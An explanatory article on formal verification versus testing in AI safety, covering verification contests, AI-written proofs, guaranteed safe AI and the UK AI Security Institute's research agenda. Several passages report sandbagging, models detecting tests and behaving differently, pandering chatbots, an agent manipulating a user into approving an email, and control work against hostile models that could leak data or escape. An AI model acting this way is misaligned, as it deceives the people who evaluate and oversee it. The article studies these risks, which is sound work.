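# Why national AI safety institutes differ in their use of formal methods

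## What are formal methods, and how do they differ from testing?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a system precisely and reasoning about everything it can do. Engineers have used them for decades on microchips, railway signals and aircraft software. Testing, which is more familiar, means running the system on some inputs and inferring from the results how it will behave on the rest. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to study the risks of advanced AI. Nearly all of them rely mainly on testing, and the attention they give to mathematical proof varies widely between countries.

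A national AI safety institute is a technical government office that studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Japanese one is known as J-AISI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three put safety evaluations at the centre of their work and that none had regulatory powers. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model. Such institutes cannot make a company pause a deployment or impose sanctions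 on it, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI. Regulators have legal powers of this kind. The EU AI Office does much of what an institute does, but it also enforces the AI Act, as the think tank CFG points out in *The AI Safety Institute Network*. Research agencies, such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), mainly fund research by others.

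### Specifications, model checking and theorem proving

Formal verification means proving that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets a written specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "The output is never above 0.6" is a specification, but "the assistant is harmless" is not, because no calculation settles whether a given answer meets it. AI companies publish documents with names like "model specification" or "constitution", but these are guidance in ordinary prose, and nobody could prove that a system meets them as written.

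A system can be verified by model checking, in which a program explores every state the system can reach. Suppose an AI agent drafts emails and a person must approve each one before it is sent. The system's state consists of whether an approval is on file and whether the current draft is the one the person approved. The specification is that no email is sent unless both are true. The only possible actions are for the person to approve the draft and for the agent to edit or send it. The software lets the agent send whenever an approval is on file.

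A model checker starts from the state with no approval and follows every possible move from every state it reaches. It soon finds a path in which a draft is approved, edited and then sent, with the old approval still on record. If the programmer changes the software so that every edit deletes the approval, only two states remain reachable. The agent can send from only one of them, where an approval is on record and it covers the current draft. The checker has covered every order of moves, so nobody has to guess which one the agent would choose.

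Exhaustive search of this kind needs a finite number of states. Theorem proving has no such limit because it uses logical steps to derive the specification from the system's definition. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) for all integers m and n. Checking individual sums could not establish this for every case. Proofs about software can run to many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them, so researchers often write them in a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, that checks every step. A reader then does not need to trust the proof's author, human or machine, but still has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it is the one that matters.

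People have long argued that formal methods are worth the effort. In *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, Butler and Johnson of NASA's Langley Research Center wrote that software on which lives depend, such as the software in civil airliners, requires rigorous mathematical verification. They taught the approach with the example of an electronic phone book, which they took from requirements through design and code to proof.

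### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Empirical evaluation means measuring what a model does on chosen tasks and inferring how it will behave elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives a typical example. With government partners, the institute wrote questions asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement. It reworded and repeated them to make a large set, put these to a variety of models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers from a model would suggest that its training to refuse is weak.

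Suppose a grader finds no failures in n independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would get through all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty, and at a million requests a day it would fail about a thousand times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million clean tests, which is a lot if each one needs an expert to set it up or read the answer.

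The arithmetic is more reliable than the assumptions behind it. The bound applies only to inputs that come from the same source as the tests, in the same proportions, and users will ask things that no tester thought of. Rewordings of one question are not independent, so 3,000 prompts built from a few hundred questions count as fewer than 3,000 tests. The grader can also miss failures. Models can now often detect that they are being tested, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason to trust test results less. If a model behaves differently when tested, its results are not a reliable guide to its behavior in use, however large the sample.

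In red teaming, people or programs actively try to make the system fail instead of testing a random sample of inputs. A single successful attack proves that the system can be made to fail. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models. It is much harder to interpret the result when a red team finds nothing. The 3/n rule does not apply, because attackers choose their inputs and learn from each attempt, and a more skilled attacker may succeed later. Similarly, in the AI Security Institute's cyber work, quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so the institute also has specialists probe the model by hand.

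Tests are good at establishing that a model can do something and poor at establishing that it cannot. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, states that evaluations can reveal specific capabilities but "cannot prove their absence". When the UK government founded its institute, it warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or assure that safeguards work, and it said that they were not intended to designate any system "safe".

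### What a proof establishes

Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on checking autonomous systems, treat estimates from samples and formal methods as separate families of technique. A very small neural network is enough to show the difference. It takes two numbers, a and b, and returns

y = 1 − ReLU(2a − b),

where ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many neural networks consist largely of steps like this one, repeated on an enormous scale. The specification is that y is at most 0.6 for every a between 0.4 and 0.6 and every b between 0.1 and 0.3.

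Interval arithmetic proves it by pushing whole ranges through the calculation in place of single numbers:

- 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- 2a − b lies between 0.5 (smallest 2a, largest b) and 1.1 (largest 2a, smallest b).
- ReLU changes nothing, because that whole range is positive.
- y = 1 − ReLU(2a − b) therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.5.

For all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, y is at most 0.5, so it never exceeds 0.6. Three thousand random tests over the same range would all have passed, but they would not have ruled out failures on 0.1% of it. If the specification had required y to be at most 0.4, the same working would have led to a counterexample at a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, where y is 0.5.

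The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the range. For example, when a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, 2a − b is −0.1, ReLU turns that into zero, and y is 1. Someone has to decide whether the range covers the inputs that matter and whether 0.6 is the right limit. Engineers use the term "validation" for deciding whether a specification captures what people need, and it can go badly wrong. Casper and colleagues give the example of chatbots that are rewarded in training for saying things users approve of, and learn to pander to each user's opinions. A proof that such a chatbot wins approval could be valid, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot does what people need.

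Interval arithmetic can also give bounds that are wider than necessary. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6, it puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, even though the answer is always 0, because it treats the two terms as if they could be different numbers. The bounds are still correct, but in a large network the extra width can build up from layer to layer until they are useless. This is one reason current tools are limited in the size of network they can verify.

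A safety case can use both tests and proofs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. For the email agent, the top claim might be that no message goes out without its user's consent. Model checking supports the part about the software's logic. Evaluators would need to observe whether people read a draft before approving it, and use inspection and red teaming to check whether the agent has some other route to the network. A gap in any of these parts leaves the top claim unsupported, however good the proof is.

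Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, which also include empirical results, expert judgement and operational data. They also explain why proof plays a smaller role for AI than it did in aviation or nuclear power. Engineers in those fields designed systems to precise specifications and could reason from the design. AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, so the argument has to rely on statistics and comparison with existing systems.

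### What a proof about AI can be about

"Formal verification of AI" can refer to four different things, and a country may be strong in one and absent from the others.

A proof can be about the neural network itself. The interval calculation, for example, used the network's fixed numerical weights to establish a fact about its outputs for a range of inputs. This kind of proof comes closest to what most people would hope for from a proof of AI safety. It is also the hardest to produce for a large model, because the calculation is so large and because the properties people care about, such as never helping with a weapon, have no formula.

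A proof can also be about the software and hardware that run the network, as in the email example, rather than the network itself. This approach is attractive because it assumes nothing about the model, however clever or hostile, since the proof covers every order of moves. But it holds only for moves that somebody thought to include. An agent that talks its user into approving a bad message has broken no rule in the specification. Even in simple cases, a proof about the network as it runs has to allow for rounding, because real chips round numbers, while the interval calculation used exact ones.

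Formal methods can also be applied to a model's outputs. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a proof assistant can check the proof regardless of how the model produced them. Similarly, software can check a delivery drone's planned route against a map of forbidden airspace without any knowledge of the planner. These checks don't require understanding the model, but specifying what a program should do remains difficult. Most of what people ask of AI, such as advice or conversation, is also neither a program nor a plan that can be checked this way.

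Finally, a theorem can be about the training process, in the form "if training meets these conditions, the resulting model has this property". UK AISI calls one version, which assumes that training has converged, an asymptotic guarantee. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes a plan to sketch safety cases for promising research agendas, find the gaps, and restate many of those gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. Testing is still needed to check whether a real training run meets the conditions of such a theorem.

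Casper and colleagues discuss proofs that AI-written code, containment measures or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools) have particular safety properties. They add that, with current models and methods, these techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. This is compatible with the first point because it concerns the systems' behavior rather than the code they write or the measures and software around them.

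### Other uses of the word "verification"

In engineering, verification often doesn't involve proof. NIST's *verification*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, includes a definition from an international quality standard under which any objective evidence that a system fulfils its requirements is enough. Other definitions in the entry are just as broad, and inspection, analysis, demonstration and testing all count as methods. One definition that NIST reproduces describes verification as a test "to prove" that a system meets its requirements, which is not how a mathematician would use "prove".

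AI policy has inherited this broad use of "verification", which covers testing as well as proof. In early plans quoted by Araujo and colleagues, the American institute promised "pre-deployment TEVV" (test, evaluation, validation and verification), a term that does not commit it to mathematical proof. Casper and colleagues classify red teaming as verification, along with formal methods and attempts to understand a model's internal workings. When the UK government complained in 2023 that outsiders could not verify the results of companies' in-house evaluations, it meant that nobody else could check the tests.

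Diplomats and arms-control experts use "verification" in yet another sense, to mean checking that a company or a state keeps a commitment. Their proposals include chips that produce trustworthy reports of who is running what, where, and how much. Casper and colleagues see such hardware as a way to check safety agreements across borders without exposing trade secrets. Mathematics may well help to secure these reports, but they would show whether a commitment was kept, which doesn't establish that the model is safe.

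Formal verification means proving that a system, or a model of it, meets a written specification. Government documents also use "verification" in looser senses, so a search for the word will greatly overstate their interest in formal methods.

### Four marks of weight

How much weight a public body gives to formal methods shows in four marks:

1. It names formal methods in its agenda.
2. It employs people to work on them.
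3. It funds work on them.
4. It accepts or requires proofs as evidence about an AI system.

Some signs of an institute's interest in formal methods are stronger than others. Naming the subject in a document costs nothing, while funding a salary or a grant takes money from something else. Requiring developers to submit a proof would be the strongest sign, but a body without legal powers can only give credit for a proof that a developer offers. The signs also mean different things for different bodies. A research agency has no developers' evidence to accept or refuse, and it may employ no proof specialists, but it may still be its country's largest supporter of formal methods.

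Published agendas are an incomplete guide to the methods an institute uses. The AI Security Institute states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it leaves out the details of its research on dual-use science, meaning the risks from models that are highly capable at scientific tasks. The UK government had already argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, since these require access to very sensitive knowledge. The absence of formal methods from an agenda is therefore only weak evidence that an institute ignores them. Judging by the rest of the British agenda, the unpublished work is probably more testing, though outsiders can't be sure. Agendas may also overstate what an institute does, as CFG warns that the stated goals of some institutes may differ from their visible actions. Job advertisements,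 grants and published papers are better evidence than a statement of aims.

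## What can proofs and tests show about today's AI systems?

Researchers can prove useful facts about small neural networks and, since 2026, about large amounts of everyday software. They cannot prove that a chatbot's answers are harmless, because frontier models are far too big for current tools. Even with better tools, researchers would need a definition of "harmless" that a proof could use, and nobody has written one.

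### How to prove a fact about a network

The ranges that interval arithmetic produces are often too wide to settle anything. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, that returns

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the specification. The true maximum is 1, because x and −x can't both be positive.

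Verifiers, which are programs that prove facts about networks, can close this gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the second term is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

A verifier can also use sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the x terms and leaves exactly 1, so y is at most 1 and the verifier doesn't need to split. In larger networks, the bounds from these lines are usually looser than the true values, and splitting closes the gap. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools in this annual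 contest combine sloping bounds with splitting and run on graphics chips.

Case splitting makes verification computationally demanding. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so n of them produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. Good verifiers rule out most cases in large groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

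One of the contest's benchmarks helps explain why. It is based on 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies them all. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, into small networks. Each network can break its specification exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

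### What the 2026 contest reached

VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same problems, with the same time limits, on cloud computers of equal cost. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in the contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a genuine counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The networks included these:

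| Network | Size | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advisers for aircraft | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ten properties of the turn advice over ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same under changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |
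| Sentence classifiers | 128 hidden neurons | The verdict stays the same across a range of rewordings |

Some of the problems for the 138-million-parameter network let only a single pixel change, so they are easier than the network's size suggests. The vision transformers are a better guide to verifying a frontier model, because chatbots are also transformers. The vision transformers were made shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they label only about 60% of images correctly. The largest openly published language models have around a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the 138-million-parameter network.

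Training a network to be verifiable helps, but it has drawbacks. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with the latest methods for doing this and gave the leading verifier 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 properties. The verifier timed out on 2,994. One classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% of the test images would keep the correct label under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, and it timed out on 6.6%. Another 11% or so would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but a change too small for most people to notice makes the classifier mislabel them.

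The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers marked one of its answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, compared with 955 from Agate, an early prototype. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code. Verifiers have bugs like other software, so anyone who relies on one needs a reason to trust it. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

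Rounding causes problems even when a verifier has no bugs, because an input very close to the limit can satisfy the specification in exact arithmetic but violate it on a real chip. In earlier verification contests, the judges allowed for rounding, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. For 2026, the organisers ruled that a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof.

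### Why "harmless" has no specification

Most of the contest's specifications have the form "if the input stays within this range, the output stays within that one". The range is easy to state for images, because making a pixel slightly brighter only slightly increases a number, and the picture still shows the same thing. It is hard to state for text. Changing "take this with food" to "take this without food" adds three letters and reverses the advice, while a complete rewording can keep the meaning. Trying every input isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

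The contest's sentence classifiers show how far researchers have got with language. One has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point and drew the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier has to prove that a small network gives the same verdict everywhere in the box. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box.

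The output is even harder to specify. An explanation of how to pick a lock is useful to both locksmiths and burglars, so its harmfulness depends on facts outside the text. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of proof-based safety plans, makes a similar argument about misinformation. Even a true statement or an authentic photo can mislead people out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where a reply will end up.

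A developer could define a harmful answer as one that a second AI model, trained on human judgements, would flag. This is precise enough for a theorem, but the theorem would show only that the second model wouldn't flag the first model's answers, and the second model can be wrong. Faster computers won't solve this problem. An institute that wanted a proof of harmlessness would first have to settle what counts as harm, and people disagree about that for moral and political reasons.

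### How AI has cut the cost of proof

Ordinary software is easier to specify, since programmers can often state exactly what a program must never do. The main obstacle to verifying it has been labour. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify.

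Language models are suited to writing formal proofs because a proof assistant catches their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. Progress was quick. In 2025, an engineer at the formal methods company Galois found that Anthropic's then-new coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager" (*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*).

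By September 2026, experts had much less to do when formalizing a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and SiliconANGLE reported that mathematicians expected it to take several years to put his proof into a form a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude did this in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The result has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

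Anthropic then reported similar results for working software in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Anthropic and its partner Theorem chose 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The researchers automatically converted each library's existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, as described in OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test tries as many inputs as time allows, but the matching specification requires that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The number of possible inputs of that length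 has more than 150 million digits.

Claude proved these specifications for the libraries' compiled code, the instructions a processor runs. The proofs total about 180 million lines in the Rocq proof assistant, and a program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines. They concern memory errors, to which *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities.

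Hardware designers have long combined proof and testing. They often prove that the smaller parts of a chip are correct, then run randomised tests on the whole design because it is too large to verify at once. If proofs take less work to produce, engineers should be able to verify larger parts of both chips and software.

For AI safety, the obvious targets for formal methods are the programs that run and contain a model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with funding from the British agency ARIA to build software that serves language models to users and comes with machine-checked proofs. One concern is that several customers' queries can share a graphics chip, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda for the field, on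 the grounds that people may be unable to monitor everything AI agents do and that agents might attack weaknesses in the systems around them. According to the paper, formal verification could secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components but would not eliminate every risk. The US think tank RAND also studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

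The first institutes chose their methods before these advances, when verifying a few thousand lines of code still took a team of specialists several years.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI system that looks for any program with a valid proof could easily choose the one that returns an empty list, because it is the easiest to prove correct.

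The proofs about the 123 libraries have a milder version of this limitation. They would still hold if a library that decodes images returned the wrong picture for every file, as long as it never crashed. Claude proved a stronger result about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, showing that the code does what the published standard for the format requires. Few programs have a standard that precise. Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to specify than most programs, since its statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means.

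A proof's guarantee also depends on the software underneath the verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run. The proof was valid but didn't cover the runtime.

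An AI system that both describes code and proves things about it may get the description wrong. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had an AI model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news. But they argue that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification. They write that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Kleppmann had predicted the same shift nine months earlier.

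AI systems can draft specifications too, but no proof assistant can check whether a draft captures what people want. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute before he co-founded the research organisation Resolution. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he forecasts that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. His largest uncertainty is whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily verified answers than at "fuzzy" ones. Proofs are about as easy to verify as any work can be, while judging a specification is a fuzzy task. If this gap in ability persists, proofs will become very easy to produce, but good specifications will stay scarce.

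### General theorems about AI systems

A theorem about training could apply to a model of any size, whereas network verifiers need more computation as the network grows. But the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. For example, it may assume that training has found the best possible model for its objective. Real training runs stop when time or money runs out, and nobody can directly measure how far the resulting model is from the best one. Irving wants a much broader portfolio of theoretical and empirical research, because he sees no compelling evidence that AI companies' alignment plans will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

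Other theorems limit what anyone can verify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility result about gatekeepers, programs that decide what an AI agent may run. A classic argument shows why such results are possible. Suppose a gatekeeper could always decide correctly whether a program would ever take a forbidden action. A program that runs a harmless calculation and then takes the forbidden action is safe exactly when the calculation never finishes. The gatekeeper could therefore work out whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must therefore fail to approve some safe ones.

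Kurt Gödel proved a related limit in 1931, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI and cited it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Neither limit rules out proofs about particular systems. A developer who cannot verify one program can write another that does the same job and is easier to verify, just as engineers avoid bridge designs whose loads they can't calculate.

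### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for proofs about AI in the real world. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world; a specification, which sets out which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as an upper bound on the risk of harm.

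Suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank. According to the world model, at least one litre drains out every minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A small program sits between the AI system and the valve. When the tank holds h litres and the AI system requests u more over the next minute, the program opens the valve only if h + u − 1 is at most 100. Because at least one litre drains out, the level after that minute is at most h + u − 1. So if the level starts at or below 100 litres, it never exceeds 100.

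As with the email agent, the proof assumes nothing about the AI system, but it does assume that the drain works. If a leaf blocks the drain when the tank is full, the program will still allow one more litre, and the tank will overflow. The overflow doesn't disprove the theorem, because the theorem is about a model that no longer describes the tank.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that this problem rules out formal guarantees against the most important threats. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a model of the physical world accurate enough for proofs to guarantee what happens in it. The essay gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes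 roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have suggested that machines which synthesise DNA should come with proofs that they can't produce dangerous pathogens. According to the essay, predicting the effect of a new virus would take a simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The essay adds that a whole-body simulation would have to start from detailed measurements of a real body, which don't exist either. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker called the DNA proposal "wildly past the state of the art".

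Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, answered both critics, and his co-author Nora Ammann also published a response. Omohundro agrees that verifying the inside of a large transformer is impractical. He proposes instead that the AI system supply a proof with each solution, and that a gatekeeper check the proof before the solution can affect the world. In his reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he wrote that engineers need to design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. He therefore does not see the halting problem (Turing's result about programs that may never finish) as an obstacle.

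Under Omohundro's proposal for machines that make DNA, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine cannot make any others. He says he never proposed a program that works out which sequences are harmless. He accepts that covering physical attacks on the machine would require a model of the device as well as its software.

This reply succeeds because it requires much less than a proof of safety. The board would still have to judge each sequence by ordinary biology, and researchers making something new would have to wait for its approval. But the result would be valuable, since an AI system that couldn't get past the list would have one fewer route to a pathogen. Critics of the larger programme accept some of this. The speaker at FAR.AI, for example, is "broadly a fan" of using AI to develop formally verified software.

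The remaining disagreement is about how much of the danger from AI passes through a point that a gatekeeper can control, such as a valve or a DNA synthesiser. Some of it clearly does, including attacks on computer systems. But a chatbot can manipulate people through what they read, and restricting it to a list of approved replies would make it almost useless. Governments have to rely on tests for harms of this kind.

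### Where tests fall short

Tests are practical for chatbots because they need only a grader who can judge individual answers, not a formal definition of harm. Their main weakness is incomplete coverage. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review by Newcomb and Ochoa, concludes that testing cannot fully capture the complex and partly random behaviour of modern models.

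The 123 open-source libraries are rare evidence of how much heavy testing can miss. All of them had already been through OSS-Fuzz, but the attempt to prove them correct still exposed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. The OSS-Fuzz tests looked for crashes, which are easy to recognise, and computers could run them around the clock. Tests of a chatbot have to cover a far larger range of inputs, and failures are harder to recognise.

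Deliberate attacks can also miss failures. The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attack methods struggle to find. A red team that relied on those methods could easily find nothing and wrongly conclude that the networks were safe. Finding no failures is even weaker evidence of safety if the model detected that it was being tested.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by failing to bring out its full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Ten attempts would all fail about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and an evaluator might conclude that the model can't do the task. A user who tried 500 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

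Better tools can help a model more than extra attempts. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's first attempt at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The breakthrough came when the company gave Claude Prove2Me, an open-source tool that helps agents choose the next step in a long task. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have recorded that the model could not produce the proof.

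## What does the UK AI Security Institute study, and where does proof come in?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mostly tests models. Its research agenda covers eleven areas. Mathematical proof has a role in only one, alignment, which is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. techUK (2025) dates the agenda to 6 May 2025. The institute described it as a snapshot of its priorities and does not appear to have published a newer one.

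### Eleven areas of research

The AI Security Institute divides its work into six kinds of risk, two areas about measurement in general, and three about solutions.

| Area | Main methods |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Automated tests, probing by experts |
| Dual-use science | Not published |
| Criminal misuse | Test questions, red teaming with subject experts |
| Autonomous systems | Tests of the skills an AI would need to escape control, fault analysis borrowed from nuclear power and aviation |
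| Societal resilience | Data on how people use AI, interviews, field observation |
| Human influence | Laboratory studies with human users, surveys |
| Science of evaluations | Statistics, experiments on the tests themselves |
| Capabilities post-training | Experiments on getting a model's best performance |
| Safeguard analysis | Attacks on models' defences |
| Control | Trials of monitoring and restrictions, safety case sketches, some theory |
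| Alignment | Mathematical proofs, safety case sketches, experiments |

Seven of the ten areas with published methods are purely empirical. Researchers in these areas run tests, experiments or surveys, or ask experts where the dangers are. The autonomous systems and control teams also use structured written arguments, and the control team does some theoretical work, but the agenda doesn't mention proofs in either area.

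The institute's work on cyber misuse is typical. By May 2025 the team responsible for it had built more than 80 automated evaluations of skills such as finding vulnerabilities, gathering intelligence on a target and developing malware. The tasks get harder in steps, up to roughly the level of a professional. The team planned to add simulated company networks, in which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack, and trials that compare novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet.

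The science of evaluations team checks how reliable such results are. Long tasks are expensive to run, so samples are small. If a model completes two tasks out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 5% to 85%. The team is exploring a statistical method that uses patterns across many tasks and models, so that results on similar tasks can narrow this range. The method involves a lot of mathematics, but it produces an estimate, which can still be wrong.

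Better statistics won't help much if a model deliberately hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the agenda, a model could misbehave so rarely that a limited number of tests would miss it, wait to misbehave until the date shows that testing must be over, or detect a test and underperform on purpose. The institute's countermeasures include monitoring a model's written reasoning and looking for signs of deception in its internal activity. Researchers can only find out by experiment whether these work.

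The control team assumes that a model may be hostile and tries to limit the harm it can do. It has sketched a safety case for a company that wants to show an AI agent won't leak sensitive information. The company would need evidence from tests that its red team brings out the model's full ability to steal data, that its safeguards work as well in use as in testing, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The institute doesn't expect the minimal controls companies now use to work against much more capable systems.

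### Asymptotic guarantees

The AI Security Institute's alignment team works on a different problem, which is how to build systems that don't try to cause harm in the first place. In a post published the day after the agenda, the team explained why it wanted to use mathematics. The team said that experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about future ones, but that full formal verification "may be too hard to realistically achieve". Its compromise is the asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a property holds if a process such as training has converged. Roughly, training has converged when more of it would bring no further improvement.

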